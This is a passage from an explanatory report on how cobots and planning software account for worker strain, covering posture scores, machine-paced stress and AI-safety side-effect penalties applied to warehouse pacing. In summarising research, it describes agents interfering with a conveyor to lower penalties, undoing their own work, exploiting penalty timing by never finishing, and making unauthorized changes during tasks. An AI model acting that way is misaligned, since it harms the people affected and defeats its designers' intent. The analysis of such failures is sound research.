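Amazon's Elderwand team wanted software to interrupt pickers who made too many movements. Robotics researchers have taken the more direct approach of having the robot improve the posture of the person next to it. They mostly use collaborative robots, or cobots, robot arms designed to work beside people without a safety fence. The cobot holds a workpiece, hands over parts or carries one end of a load, and its controller moves the object to where the person's posture score is lower. The ergonomic metric is therefore part of the optimizer's objective, rather than a tool that an inspector applies afterwards.

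These robots lower the score in small laboratory tests. It is much less certain that they protect people, because the scores barely change when someone has to repeat a movement more often, and most experiments give no figures for how long the work took.

### From joint angles to a score

Most of these robots use one of two worksheets that ergonomists normally fill in by hand. McAtamney and Corlett published the Rapid Upper Limb Assessment (RULA) in 1993, and Hignett and McAtamney published the Rapid Entire Body Assessment (REBA) in 2000. RULA scores run from 1 to 7 and REBA scores from 1 to 15, and a higher score means a riskier posture. In both, the observer sorts each joint angle into a range, gives it points, and uses look-up tables to combine the points.

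The table below scores someone who leans forward to take a 3-kilogram box from a robot.

| REBA step | Posture | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trunk | Bent forward 25° (range 20° to 60°) | 3 points |
| Neck | Bent less than 20° | 1 point |
| Legs | Straight, weight on both feet | 1 point |
| Table A, plus load | Load under 5 kg adds nothing | Score A = 2 |
| Upper arms | Raised 60° (range 45° to 90°) | 3 points |
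| Lower arms | Elbows bent 30° (outside 60° to 100°) | 2 points |
| Wrists | Bent 20° (more than 15°) | 2 points |
| Table B, plus grip | Good handles add nothing | Score B = 5 |
| Table C | Combines scores A and B | 4 |
| Activity | Three times a minute adds nothing | Final score = 4 |

A score of 4 counts as medium risk, but quite different postures can get that score. If the person also twists at the waist, the trunk gets a fourth point and score A rises to 3, but the final score is still 4. Amani and Akhavian (2024), in *Ergonomic Optimization in Worker-Robot Bimanual Object Handover*, report the same scores for people who twisted to reach an off-centre box, but thought the twisted posture was significantly more straining.

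In other places a tiny change in posture has a large effect on the score. Lowering the upper arms in the example from 46 degrees to 44 cuts the final score from 4 to 2, while raising them from 46 degrees to 100 leaves it at 4.

### Turning the steps into a slope

Optimization software often calculates the gradient, which is how much the score would change if each joint moved slightly, and changes the posture in the direction that lowers the score fastest. Where the score is flat, the gradient is zero, and where the score jumps, the gradient is undefined. If the person's arms are at 60 degrees, the robot gets no indication that lowering them would help. The software can instead try thousands of postures at random and keep the best, but this can take minutes, and by then the person will have moved.

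Yazdani, Sabbagh Novin and colleagues (2021), in *DULA*, replaced the RULA worksheet with a neural network that gives almost the same scores without the steps. The next year, Yazdani, Sabbagh Novin and colleagues (2022), in *DULA and DEBA*, added a second network for REBA. They generated 6 million postures for each worksheet and scored them with a script that several ergonomists had checked. They then trained each network to minimize the average squared error,

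(1/N) × Σ (yᵢ − f(qᵢ, θ))²,

where N is the number of postures, yᵢ is the worksheet score of posture i, qᵢ stands for its joint angles, θ for details of the task such as the load, and f for the network's output. That output can be any number, such as 3.4. When rounded, it matched RULA for 99.73 percent of the test postures and REBA for 99.16 percent. Each round of optimization with the RULA network took about 0.19 seconds, compared with 162 seconds for a random search with the original worksheet.

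These percentages measure agreement with the worksheets, not how well the scores predict injuries. All postures on one step have the same score in the training data, so a network that copied the worksheets perfectly would be flat there too. Any slope in the network's output there comes from smoothing between neighbouring scores, not from evidence that 50 degrees is safer than 60.

Other researchers use simpler formulas. *Integrating Ergonomics and Manipulability for Upper Limb Postural Optimization* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces REBA's stepped scores for the shoulder and elbow with sloping lines, though its printed formula still jumps from about 1.1 to 2 when the shoulder passes 45 degrees. *Interactive Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) scores a posture by how far its joint angles are from an ideal posture. This is fast to compute, but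 the result is not a RULA score, even though the paper uses RULA to choose the ideal.

Amani and Akhavian kept the steps and used reinforcement learning, trial and error guided by rewards. Their program moved a virtual box around a virtual worker and earned larger rewards for positions with better scores. It used a finer score based on separate results for parts of the body, because many small improvements don't change the score from REBA's last table. In all ten runs, it found a position with the best score within two minutes, although only 0.004 percent of the possible positions had that score. A robot could then bring real boxes to that position, but it would not adjust if the person moved differently from the model.

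### How the robot responds

Shafti, Ataka and colleagues (2018), in *Real-time Robot-assisted Ergonomics*, built an early robot that responds to posture as the person works. A depth camera tracked the person's joints, and motion sensors in a glove and wristband measured the wrist. The software calculated the angle between the trunk and the upper arm as

α = cos⁻¹ [(t − n) · (e − s) ÷ (|t − n| × |e − s|)],

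where t, n, e and s are the positions of the torso, neck, elbow and shoulder. It calculated the other angles similarly and looked up the RULA score for the arm. If the score was above 1, the best possible, the software searched for the cause. It checked first whether the arm pointed sideways, then the wrist, and then whether the arm was too far forward or back.

The robot then moved the workpiece so that the person's hand would follow it and the arm would return to a neutral position. If a 30-centimetre upper arm points 40 degrees forward, the elbow is 30 × sin 40°, or 19 centimetres, too far forward and 30 × (1 − cos 40°), or 7 centimetres, too high. The robot moves the workpiece 19 centimetres towards the person and 7 centimetres down, measures the posture again and corrects any remaining error.

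This robot's only goal was to improve posture, but a factory robot also has to get the job done, so its designer must decide which goal comes first. *Sociable and Ergonomic Human-Robot Collaboration through Action Recognition* (Tassi, Iodice and colleagues, 2022) gives a mobile robot three goals in strict order: to follow its planned motion accurately, to stay within the workspace it shares with the person, and to find the hand position with the best posture score. A lower goal cannot override a higher one, so posture improves only as far as the first two goals allow. A hard limit on the score would put posture first, and the robot would have to delay or change any movement that pushed the person's score above the limit.

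To save computing time, Tassi and colleagues calculated the scores for different hand positions in advance, with separate maps for short, average and tall people. They assumed that people of the same build reach for the same point in much the same way, which may not hold for someone with a stiff shoulder or an injured wrist. *Towards Online Robot Interaction Adaptation to Human Upper-limb Mobility Impairments* (2025) tested a robot that allows for such restrictions when choosing where to hand over an object. In one test, seated participants simulated a blocked wrist. A simpler method, which picked the point closest to the hand, chose a higher position that made a participant reach forward and then pull the arm back. Participants rated physical demand and effort lower with the robot that accounted for their restriction.

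### Tests with people

Shafti and colleagues tested their robot on five people. Each held a 900-gram weight, about as heavy as a welding gun, and reached for six marks on a cardboard box the robot held. They kept the hand on each mark for 20 seconds without moving their feet or bending their back. When the robot kept the box still, the average RULA arm score was as high as 3 for some of the marks on the bottom of the box and close to 1 for those on the top. When the robot adjusted the box, the score stayed around 1 for all six.

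However, muscle sensors showed no significant difference in effort. The researchers had expected this, because the weight was the same and none of the postures was extreme. They started recording only after the robot had finished moving the box, so the results exclude the time people spent waiting.

In the 2025 carrying experiment by Li and colleagues, three people and a two-armed robot carried boxes and small tables weighing 3 to 4.5 kilograms. Each person took hold of the object in a posture they chose, and the robot then moved its end of the object to guide them into a better one. The table shows the average fall in activity across eight arm and shoulder muscles.

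| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 6 | 15 | 9 |
| Average muscle activity | −17% | −37% | −39% |
| Activity of the hardest-working muscle | −9% | −38% | −42% |

These reductions are large, and they are better evidence than a lower posture score because the robot was not directly minimizing muscle activity. But the original posture always came first, so part of the reduction may have come from people relaxing as they got used to the load. In one trial, average muscle activity fell by 36 percent but activity in one left-arm muscle rose by half, so the robot had shifted some of the load to that muscle.

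The drilling experiment by Li and colleagues made a stricter comparison, testing their planner against one that took the shortest path between the same points. Over 27 trials, the robot held a workpiece and guided three people towards the place where they would drill. The new planner lowered their average posture scores by 3.1, 7.3 and 10.3 percent, and most of the muscles measured worked less. When two other participants carried large objects with the robot, the score fell by 0.7 to 5.6 percent per arm. The smallest of these differences was well within the normal variation between trials.

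Li and colleagues conclude that factories could use the method "without compromising throughput or safety", but they give no task times, and there are none for the carrying experiment either. Yazdani and colleagues found that the task took longer when a simulated person followed the robot's advice. They also recorded four students lifting, pushing, pulling and reaching, but only to check that the networks gave the same scores as the worksheets.

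In Amani and Akhavian's test, five people wore virtual reality headsets and reached for a weightless virtual box. Their REBA scores, based on photographs of their real postures, were lower when the box arrived at the optimized position. The researchers assigned everyone the lowest neck score because the headset's narrow view made people turn their heads more than usual.

Engineers can also design the robot's body to reduce strain. *Towards Shared Embodied Intelligence in Humanoid Robots through Optimization Development and Testing* (2026) describes a humanoid robot whose proportions were optimized for lifting loads with a person. In a computer model of the person, the new proportions reduced stress on the back at every load height, with the largest reduction at the base of the spine in one of the two designs. Unlike a posture score, joint torque fully accounts for the load's weight, but both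 measures describe a single lift, regardless of how many follow.

### More repetitions at the same score

REBA adds one activity point when someone repeats a movement more than four times a minute, and RULA has a similar rule. Going from three reaches a minute to five therefore adds a point, but going from five to ten adds nothing. By contrast, doubling the pace in the lifting example from the Kent inspection multiplied the lifting index by two and a half. Yazdani and colleagues left the activity point out of their REBA network because it stays the same throughout a task. This omission is reasonable for a robot that can only change posture, but it means that slowing down would not lower the score the robot minimizes.

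Suppose a picker walks for 24 seconds, which scores 1, and then handles an item for 12 seconds, which scores 4. Robots then bring the shelves to the picker and present each item at a better height, so the handling posture scores only 2. The picker now handles five items a minute, which adds the activity point and brings the total to 3. Ergonomists usually score the worst posture in a job, so the job's score improves from 4 to 3 even though the picker handles three times as many items.

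An average over time works better because it rises from 2 to 3 when the picker loses the low-scoring walks. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) calculates such time-weighted RULA scores from motion-capture suits and also uses people's own reports of how hard they exerted themselves. But if the picker worked twice as fast in the same postures, the average would still be 3. A firm that wanted to control repetition would need a separate limit on movements per minute.

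### Do high scores predict injury?

Yazdani and colleagues (2021) call RULA and REBA "scientifically validated", citing one study of ergonomics programmes for schoolchildren and another of an eight-week exercise programme for computer users. Such studies can show that a programme helped its participants, but not that workers with high scores later get injured more often.

The evidence from the worksheets' developers is modest. When Hignett and McAtamney introduced REBA, they reported that observers agreed on 62 to 85 percent of the body-part codes, excluding the upper arm. McAtamney and Corlett tested RULA on keyboard operators in a laboratory and found that scores for the neck and lower arm were associated with reported pain or discomfort. Many later studies also measured posture and pain at about the same time, so they can't rule out that pain had changed how people moved. Researchers have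 rarely followed workers over time the way they did for the lifting index.

The jumps between scores in the worksheets also magnify the small errors that even the best camera systems make. In the box example, a two-degree error near the 45-degree boundary could double or halve the score.

The scores may still be good enough for a robot to steer its co-worker away from obviously awkward postures, such as working with the arms above the head. But like the lifting index, they provide no basis for deciding how much extra load a given gain in output is worth.

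### When the machine sets the pace

A robot that improves a worker's posture may also control the timing of their work. The best-known older study of machine-paced work is *Social psychological and neuroendocrine stress reactions in highly mechanised work* (Johansson, Aronsson and Lindström, 1978). It compared 14 workers at a Swedish sawmill who had repetitive, machine-paced jobs with 10 who had more control over their work. The machine-paced group had more adrenaline, a stress hormone, in their urine, and the level rose during the shift while it fell in the other group. But the machine-paced jobs also isolated workers, required constant attention and affected the pay of others at the mill, so it is hard to know how much of the difference came from the pace.

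Experiments with cobots can separate some of these causes. In *The effect of human autonomy and robot work pace on perceived workload* (Van Dijk, Baltrusch and colleagues, 2023), 20 people each filled boards with coloured tiles alongside a robot, with the person and the robot each completing one row. Participants had to count the symbols on the back of each tile before placing it, which made them slower than the robot. In one condition the person chose the order and the robot followed. In the other two the robot led, either working one tile ahead or waiting for the person to finish before placing its next tile. The robot arm moved at the same speed in all three conditions.

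Participants then filled in the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that rates workload on six scales, five of them for demands and one for performance.

| | Person leads | Fast robot leads | Slow robot leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between the person's tiles | 6.8 seconds | 7.5 seconds | 8.5 seconds |
| Workload compared with the fast robot | Lower on all five demand scales | – | Lower for mental demand and time pressure |

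People worked fastest when they were in charge, and found the work easier than with the fast robot. This suggests that control over the order and start of the work can matter more than speed. But each board had a fixed 90-second slot, so finishing early gave people a longer break and did not increase output. Participants also rated the physical demand lower when they led, though the physical work was the same, so frustration or time pressure probably influenced their other answers. They spent only about 15 minutes in each condition, far less than a shift.

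*Understanding Workers' Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration* (Bassi, Orso and colleagues, 2025) reviews 46 studies of cobots. In several, control helped. Fraboni and colleagues found that participants reported a lower workload when they could set the robot's speed, and Pollak and colleagues measured less stress when people controlled the robot manually than when it acted on its own. But Sadrfaridpour and Wang found that manual control raised the workload compared with assisted control. The effect may depend on what people control, since deciding when to start the next tile takes little effort, while steering a robot is an additional task.

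The findings on speed also conflict. In a virtual factory, Koppenborg and colleagues found more anxiety and a higher workload when the robot moved at 1,400 millimetres a second than at 750. *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (2026) found that changing the robot's speed or its distance from the person had no significant effect on NASA-TLX scores. Workload was fairly low in all four conditions, perhaps because the robot moved predictably.

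Many of these experiments vary how fast the arm moves, which differs from how often the person must act. A fast arm can frighten someone who has plenty of time, while a person working with a slow arm may still have to keep up a relentless pace. A robot can also be too slow for the worker. *Socially interactive industrial robots* (2025) describes an assembly task that took the robot about 50 seconds at the highest speed EU safety rules allowed, while the worker needed only half as long. Workers were supposed to finish as many assemblies as they could, so the researchers expected the waiting to cause boredom and frustration.

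Another reason for caution is that only 61 of the review's 1,031 participants were identified as workers, and only two of its 46 studies took place in real workplaces. In one of those, at a food company, most operators said they felt less stress and physical discomfort after the cobots arrived.

### Measuring stress in the body

Questionnaires interrupt the work, so a robot that adjusts its pace to the person needs a signal it can read continuously. Sweat changes the skin's electrical properties, and the time between heartbeats varies less under stress. Bassi and colleagues cite studies by Fujita and colleagues and by Gervasi and colleagues in which faster robot movements, at 1,000 millimetres a second, increased the skin signals. Arai and colleagues found the same increase when the robot worked one metre from the person instead of one and a half or two.

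Some researchers have already used such signals to control robots. In one experiment in the review, Eyam and colleagues adjusted the robot's speed according to the person's brain activity, which reduced stress. Messeri and colleagues measured heart rate variability and found the most stress when the robot set its pace only to raise the person's output.

These signals are hardest to interpret in physical jobs. *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction for fixed-path and real-time motion planning algorithms* measured skin conductance with a wristband, but the readings rose steadily as people worked, whatever the robot did. The study used only heart rate to decide when the robot should slow down. Heart rate also rises with physical effort, so a robot that relied on it might slow down for someone lifting a heavy part and miss the stress of someone sitting still and struggling to keep up. *Ergonomic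 human-robot collaboration in industry* (2023) describes how to estimate mental load during physical work from breathing rate and skin temperature combined, but the method requires an airflow sensor that is impractical to wear in a factory.

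## Penalties and limits for strain in planning algorithms

Planning software can often change how many parts a worker handles in a day, while a cobot that improves the worker's posture usually can't. The software assigns tasks to people, puts orders in sequence and sets the interval between them, so a firm could build a penalty for strain, or a limit on it, into the plan. AI safety researchers have developed general penalties for side effects and tested them mostly in tiny simulated worlds. Specialists in operations research, the use of mathematical models to plan production and logistics, have instead put ergonomic scores for particular tasks into their models.

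### Reward minus a weighted deviation

Lindner and colleagues write most of the proposed impact penalties in one general form,

R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ × d(s, b),

where s is the current state of the world, R_spec is the reward the designer specified, b is the baseline, d measures how far s deviates from b, and λ is the weight. The designer therefore has to choose a baseline, a deviation measure and a weight. In a warehouse, R_spec might be the number of items packed, b a picker's condition under some other way of working, d the extra fatigue, and λ the number of items the firm would give up to avoid one unit of it.

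Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) argue in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* for penalizing side effects rather than banning them outright. A ban on irreversible changes would stop an agent from making an omelette, whatever the reward, because it has to break eggs. A well-chosen penalty would allow the omelette and still protect a vase in the agent's path, because the agent can easily walk around it. Work inevitably tires people, so a warehouse couldn't ban fatigue either. But Krakovna and colleagues accept that constraints work well when the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid. A firm can set such a constraint as a limit that allows moderate fatigue.

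### Fatigue and lost options

Krakovna and colleagues measure deviation by relative reachability, which is based on the idea that harm destroys options. If an agent needs n steps to get from state x to state y, the reachability of y from x is γⁿ, where γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If the agent can never get there, it is 0. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all N possible states,

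d(s, b) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where R(s; y) is the reachability of y from s. In one test, an agent had to push a box out of its way. The shortest route left the box stuck in a corner, which put many states out of reach for good. Agents with this penalty took a slightly longer route and pushed the box somewhere they could still move it.

Fatigue draws a smaller penalty than permanent injury because it heals. Suppose the model records whether a picker is fresh or tired, and a tired picker needs ten steps of rest to recover. With γ at 0.99, one of the values Krakovna and colleagues used, tiring the picker reduces the reachability of a state with a fresh picker from 1 to 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. An injury that never healed would reduce it to 0, so the penalty for the injury is about ten times as large. Setting γ to 1 penalizes only irreversible changes, so the penalty for fatigue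 is zero. The software could then exhaust the picker every day for years without penalty, as long as a night's sleep was enough to recover.

Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measures options by the goals an agent could still achieve. The designer adds a set of auxiliary goals and charges the agent for changing how well it could pursue them:

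penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent's reward is the task reward minus this penalty, which is multiplied by λ and divided by a scaling factor.

Turner and colleagues had factory work in mind, and list "workers should not be injured" among the properties they want. They tested this in a grid where an agent had to reach a goal without bumping into a person who paced back and forth. An ordinary agent walked into the person, while the agent with the penalty went around. The penalty's auxiliary goals were random and had nothing to do with people, and the method worked with as few as five. The result is less reassuring about strain, because a collision in that grid removes the person, which changes what the agent can do next, while a picker with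 an aching shoulder is still at the station and can still pick the next item.

If a model has no variable for the worker's physical state, it treats tired and rested pickers as the same, and both penalties are zero. Warehouse planning models often lack such a variable. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers* (2022) represents pickers as a set of identical workers who visit locations. *Dynamic AGV Task Allocation in Intelligent Warehouses* (2023) also plans for people and robots together, to maximize the number of orders. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Order Picking in Warehouse Operations* (2024) assumes that the picking device carries out every instruction without error, which excludes human behaviour altogether.

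Adding fatigue to the model solves only part of the problem, because both penalties measure what the optimizer can still do rather than what the worker can still do. If a fresh picker can take over from a tired one, the optimizer loses almost no ability, so the penalty would protect workers who are hard to replace but do little for temporary staff. Attainable utility preservation also penalizes improvements, since it counts gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this so that an agent would not gain by preventing people from switching it off, but in a warehouse it could discourage the software from bringing a lifting aid that lets a picker do more.

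*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that impact measures suit only simple settings such as grid worlds, because they require states that the agent can observe. That is slightly too strong, since Turner and others have used one such measure, attainable utility, in a more complicated simulated environment. But fatigue is hard to observe, so planning software would have to estimate it from scans, sensors or workers' reports.

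### Which baseline?

A firm that has just installed robots may want to compare the new job with the old one. Suppose walking uses 4 units of energy a minute and handling items uses 3. In the old job, a picker walked for 40 minutes an hour and handled items for 20, using 220 units. At the robot station, the same person handles items for all 60 minutes and uses 180. By this measure the new job is 18 percent easier, so a penalty that applies only to increases in energy use would be zero, even though the picker's arms work three times as long. The software could speed up the handling until it used 3.67 units a minute before any penalty applied.

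Comparing the robot station with the old job is a fair way to judge whether automation saved energy. To judge whether the software now sets too hard a pace, a better baseline is the same station at a moderate pace, such as 200 items an hour with 20 minutes of lighter work. Handling 300 items an hour is then 50 percent above the baseline. Someone must still decide what pace is moderate, and the evidence on injury risk supports only a rough answer.

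AI safety researchers have mostly used baselines that need no such judgement. The simplest is the starting state, which for a picker would be their condition at the beginning of the shift. Krakovna and colleagues show a problem with this baseline in a grid with a sushi conveyor belt and a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so agents with either of the two penalties took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. Warehouse software with this baseline would be penalised for fatigue it hadn't caused, for example from a long walk at lunch, and would reduce its penalty by preventing the walk.

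The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. It avoids this kind of interference but can encourage an agent to undo its own work. In another test, agents earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and some then put it back on the belt because it would have been smashed without them. To prevent this, Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment.

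Lindner and colleagues point out that undoing an effect is sometimes desirable, for example when an agent closes a door it had to open. A rest break after heavy lifting similarly undoes fatigue. With the inaction baseline, the software keeps incurring a penalty for a picker's fatigue until the picker recovers, so scheduling a break directly reduces its total penalty. With the stepwise baseline, it incurs a penalty once for assigning the lift, and a later break does not reduce it. To include delayed effects, the stepwise method also forecasts what would happen if the agent took one action and then did nothing more. For a picker, this forecast includes a rest after every item, although the next item is due in 12 seconds, so it understates how tired the picker will be.

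### Agents that count other people's welfare

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, object that such penalties take into account only the agent's own future abilities. Their agent counts what happens to others. During its task, it receives its own reward multiplied by α₁. When it finishes in state s′, it also receives

γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′),

where V(s′) is the reward that someone else can expect from the state the agent leaves behind, and P(V) is the probability that V is the right estimate. The weights α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients". At α₂ = 0 the agent ignores everyone else, and at α₁ = 0 it ignores its own reward.

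In the main experiments, two agents each had to fetch materials, use a key to enter a factory and make a box. There was only one key. The table gives the results when both agents acted at the same time and α₁ was 1.

| Caring coefficient α₂ | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

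An agent with a very low coefficient left with the key, so the other agent could not finish. A coefficient just above 1/90 was enough to make the first agent return the key, because doing so lowered its own score by 1 point and saved the other agent 90. With a coefficient above 1, the first agent also let the other go first, giving up 8 points so that the other gained 8.

In a warehouse, even a small penalty for strain should lead a planning algorithm to store heavy items at waist height, because this helps the picker a lot and barely reduces output. Whether the algorithm slows the pace of work depends much more on the size of the penalty, because a slower pace directly reduces output.

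An agent that gives one person's welfare a large weight can harm someone else. In a second grid, a neighbour lost 20 points whenever anyone crossed a garden that lay on the shortest path. The agent took a longer route when the neighbour's coefficient was 1. When the coefficient was 10, it spent 50 points on a fence, which forced a third agent to take the longer route as well. Alamdari and colleagues also describe a version that considers only whoever would be worst off, which could keep software from sparing most pickers strain at the expense of one.

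It is hard to know what V should be for a real picker. Alamdari and colleagues did not try to solve this, and they note that different people's rewards may be on different scales. Their method also penalizes the agent for harm to others only when it finishes, so the agent may gain by never finishing. They prove that this can't happen if every step gives the agent a negative reward and there is no discounting, but warehouse software that earns a point per item doesn't meet the first condition. It might do better by extending the shift. A firm could avoid this by using their version for agents that act simultaneously, which counts the others' rewards at every step.

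Some researchers have tried to get around the missing estimate by having the agent imagine itself in the other's place. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) takes this approach and describes it as complementary to general impact penalties. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) combined it with such penalties in a grid where an agent could smash water vats, some with a person trapped inside.

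In one version, an agent with neither a side-effect penalty nor an empathy term rescued the person in 98.7 percent of runs, apparently because the vat blocked its shortest route. Adding the penalty cut this to 0.3 percent, since a rescue meant breaking a vat. Adding the empathy term raised it to 99.8 percent. A general penalty for change can therefore prevent help as well as harm. But the empathy term worked because the agent could fall into a vat itself and learn the consequences. Scheduling software can't experience shoulder strain, so it would still need measurements or reports from the workers who can.

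Language models may also give some weight to others' welfare even when no one has set a coefficient for it. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measured how many conversation threads Claude, Anthropic's model, would leave unreviewed to intervene on behalf of another AI system. Claude always intervened when this meant leaving fewer than three threads unreviewed, but its choices also depended on the recipient's label and on how the task framed Claude's role. The recipients were not human workers, but the result is a reason to set the weight on strain explicitly rather than rely on a model's default behavior.

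### Ergonomic scores in production planning

Production planners have a simpler way to represent strain, which is to give every task a score. Vinetti, Roselli and Fabian (2025), in *A Multi-Worker Assembly Line Rebalancing with Spatial and Ergonomic Considerations*, worked with a manufacturer of construction equipment whose engineers reassign tasks by hand when demand changes. Each task in their model has a duration and an ergonomic score from 1 (low risk) to 5 (high risk). The program minimizes

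−MSF + Δl + Δh,

where MSF measures how much of the old arrangement survives, Δl is the gap in working time between the busiest and least busy worker, and Δh is the gap between the highest and lowest total ergonomic score. In their tests, the researchers rescaled the three terms and weighted them equally. Output is not in the formula. It enters as a hard limit, because each worker's tasks must fit within the cycle time, the interval at which products move to the next station.

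The model can therefore divide strain among workers but can't reduce it, because every task has to go to someone and the scores for one product have a fixed total. In the invented example below, two workers share four five-minute tasks with scores of 5, 1, 4 and 2. The fairest split gives each worker a total of 6.

| | 12-minute cycle | 10-minute cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Products per hour | 5 | 6 |
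| Each worker's score per product | 6 | 6 |
| Gap between workers (Δh) | 0 | 0 |
| Each worker's score per hour | 30 | 36 |
| Idle time per hour | 10 minutes | 0 |

Output and each worker's load per hour both rise by 20 percent, and the workers lose all their pauses, but Δh is zero in both columns. The scores also don't account for duration, so one minute at a score of 5 counts the same as seven minutes at 5.

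Vinetti and colleagues tested the model on artificial lines with 10 to 40 tasks, using the fewest workers who could meet the cycle time. Changing the weights often produced the same plan because the constraints left few alternatives. Firms that rely on a strain penalty may therefore find that even a heavy one changes nothing if the output target uses up all the slack.

*A multi parallel mixed-model disassembly line and its balancing optimization* (2025) weighs output per worker directly against strain on a line that takes old cars apart. One objective minimizes the number of workstations, which saves on wages and equipment. The other minimizes staff fatigue, calculated as the total energy the tasks require divided by the number of workstations.

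If every task must still be done and each takes a fixed amount of energy, the only way to reduce average fatigue is to add workstations. Suppose the tasks take 1,200 units. The average is 120 units with 10 stations and 100 with 12. Reducing average fatigue by a sixth therefore requires 20 percent more stations and, with one person at each, lowers output per person by a sixth. A manager could choose how much output per person to give up for lower fatigue. But the paper introduces the fatigue measure to prevent uneven loads, and an average can't do that, because two stations at 50 and 150 units have the same average as two at 100.

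Neither measure accounts for how fatigue builds up during a shift. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2009), in *Multi-Objective Optimisation Method for Posture Prediction and Analysis*, made the same criticism of earlier methods that minimized only the stress on muscles or joints. They added the effect of time to a model that chooses postures, and applied it to drilling in aircraft assembly. Without something similar, a planner can't account for rest and counts 60 lifts in ten minutes the same as 60 lifts in an hour.

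### A penalty and a limit at peak season

A simple example shows how differently penalties and limits behave when demand rises. Suppose each item is worth v to the firm, a picker handles r items an hour, and the software maximizes

v × r − w × (r ÷ 200)²,

where w is the weight on strain. The best rate is the point at which one more item adds as much penalty as value. Setting the derivative, v − w × r ÷ 20,000, to zero gives

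r = 20,000 × v ÷ w.

With v = 1 and w = 100, the software sets the rate at 200 items an hour. If each item's value doubles at peak season, it sets the rate at 400. The extra 200 items add 400 to the reward, while the penalty rises by only 300, from 100 to 400. A hard limit of 200 items an hour would keep the rate at 200 even at peak season.

| Value of an item | Penalty only | Limit of 200 only | Both |
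|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (quiet season) | 100 an hour | 200 an hour | 100 an hour |
| 1 (normal) | 200 an hour | 200 an hour | 200 an hour |
| 2 (peak season) | 400 an hour | 200 an hour | 200 an hour |

The firm and its customers receive the extra value from the 400, while the picker bears the strain and is no better able to tolerate it in December. This weakens the argument an economist might make that items worth twice as much justify more strain. The limit's weakness is that it doesn't penalize strain below 200, so the software sets the pace at 200 even when the items are worth little. Using both a penalty and a limit avoids this. Amazon's injury threshold and pick limit were both hard limits, with no penalty below them.

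A firm could also keep the rate at 200 by doubling w whenever v doubles. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, under their penalty, multiplying the task reward and the weight by the same factor leaves the best behaviour unchanged. A manager who raises the value of an item but forgets to raise the weight to match therefore weakens the protection.

Lindner and colleagues explain the link between penalties and limits using Lagrange multipliers, the weights at which a penalized problem has the same solution as one with a fixed limit. In the example, the multiplier for a limit of 200 is 100 in normal weeks and 200 at peak. Software can search for this value itself. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) do this in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* for a different problem, protecting trained agents against deliberately disturbed inputs.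 They show that existing methods in effect fix the multiplier in advance, and they adjust it during training instead. Warehouse software could similarly raise w whenever pickers exceeded 200, but the pickers would work too fast until w was high enough.

Setting the weight by trial and error is risky. Designers often start with a high weight and reduce it until the agent does something useful, but Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction can take the agent from doing nothing to doing harm. In Turner and colleagues' grids, the agent never reached its goal with any weight above 1. The change is less abrupt in the picker example, where halving w only doubles the rate, but that is still enough to hurt someone.

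### Rules for single actions

Recent work on AI agents that use software tools often replaces the measured deviation with a list of forbidden or permitted actions. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) rewarded agents for completing a task and penalized violations that a program could detect, such as destructive commands. On a benchmark of computer tasks, violations fell from 3.7 to 0.7 per attempt. Task success did not differ significantly, but it was only about 10 percent with or without the penalty, so the test provides little evidence of how much the penalty reduces output.

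When Li and Shi used a penalty without a reward for the task, the success rate fell to zero in every training run because doing nothing was the safest choice. They recommend penalizing identifiable bad actions and never a lack of progress. A skipped rest break or a twentieth lift in one minute would qualify as a bad action, but "fatigue" would not.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines side effects by permission, so it needs no baseline or weight. Each of its 201 office tasks comes with a list of changes the user has authorized, and any other change the agent makes counts as collateral damage. Across 11 language models, 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal also included an unauthorized change, but the figure was 4.1 percent when the request was unambiguous. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for the wider problem of an agent completing a harmless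 task but causing unintended harm along the way.

Permission lists work poorly for strain because the harm usually comes from permitted actions. A picker may have a sore wrist after 2,400 picks, all of which the software was allowed to assign. A rule to limit strain has to count each person's actions over time.

### Dividing the work between two people

Suppose a warehouse needs 500 items an hour from two pickers. It could ask each for 250, or ask one for 400 and the other for 100. If the penalty is proportional to the rate, the software has no reason to prefer either plan, because both add up to 500. With the squared penalty from the earlier example, and w at 100, the even split costs

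100 × (1.25² + 1.25²) = 312.5,

and the uneven split costs

100 × (2² + 0.5²) = 425.

The software therefore divides the work evenly. A limit of 300 items per person would also forbid the uneven split, even if it were much more productive. A limit of 200 would forbid both plans, so the warehouse would have to find a third picker or accept only 400 items.

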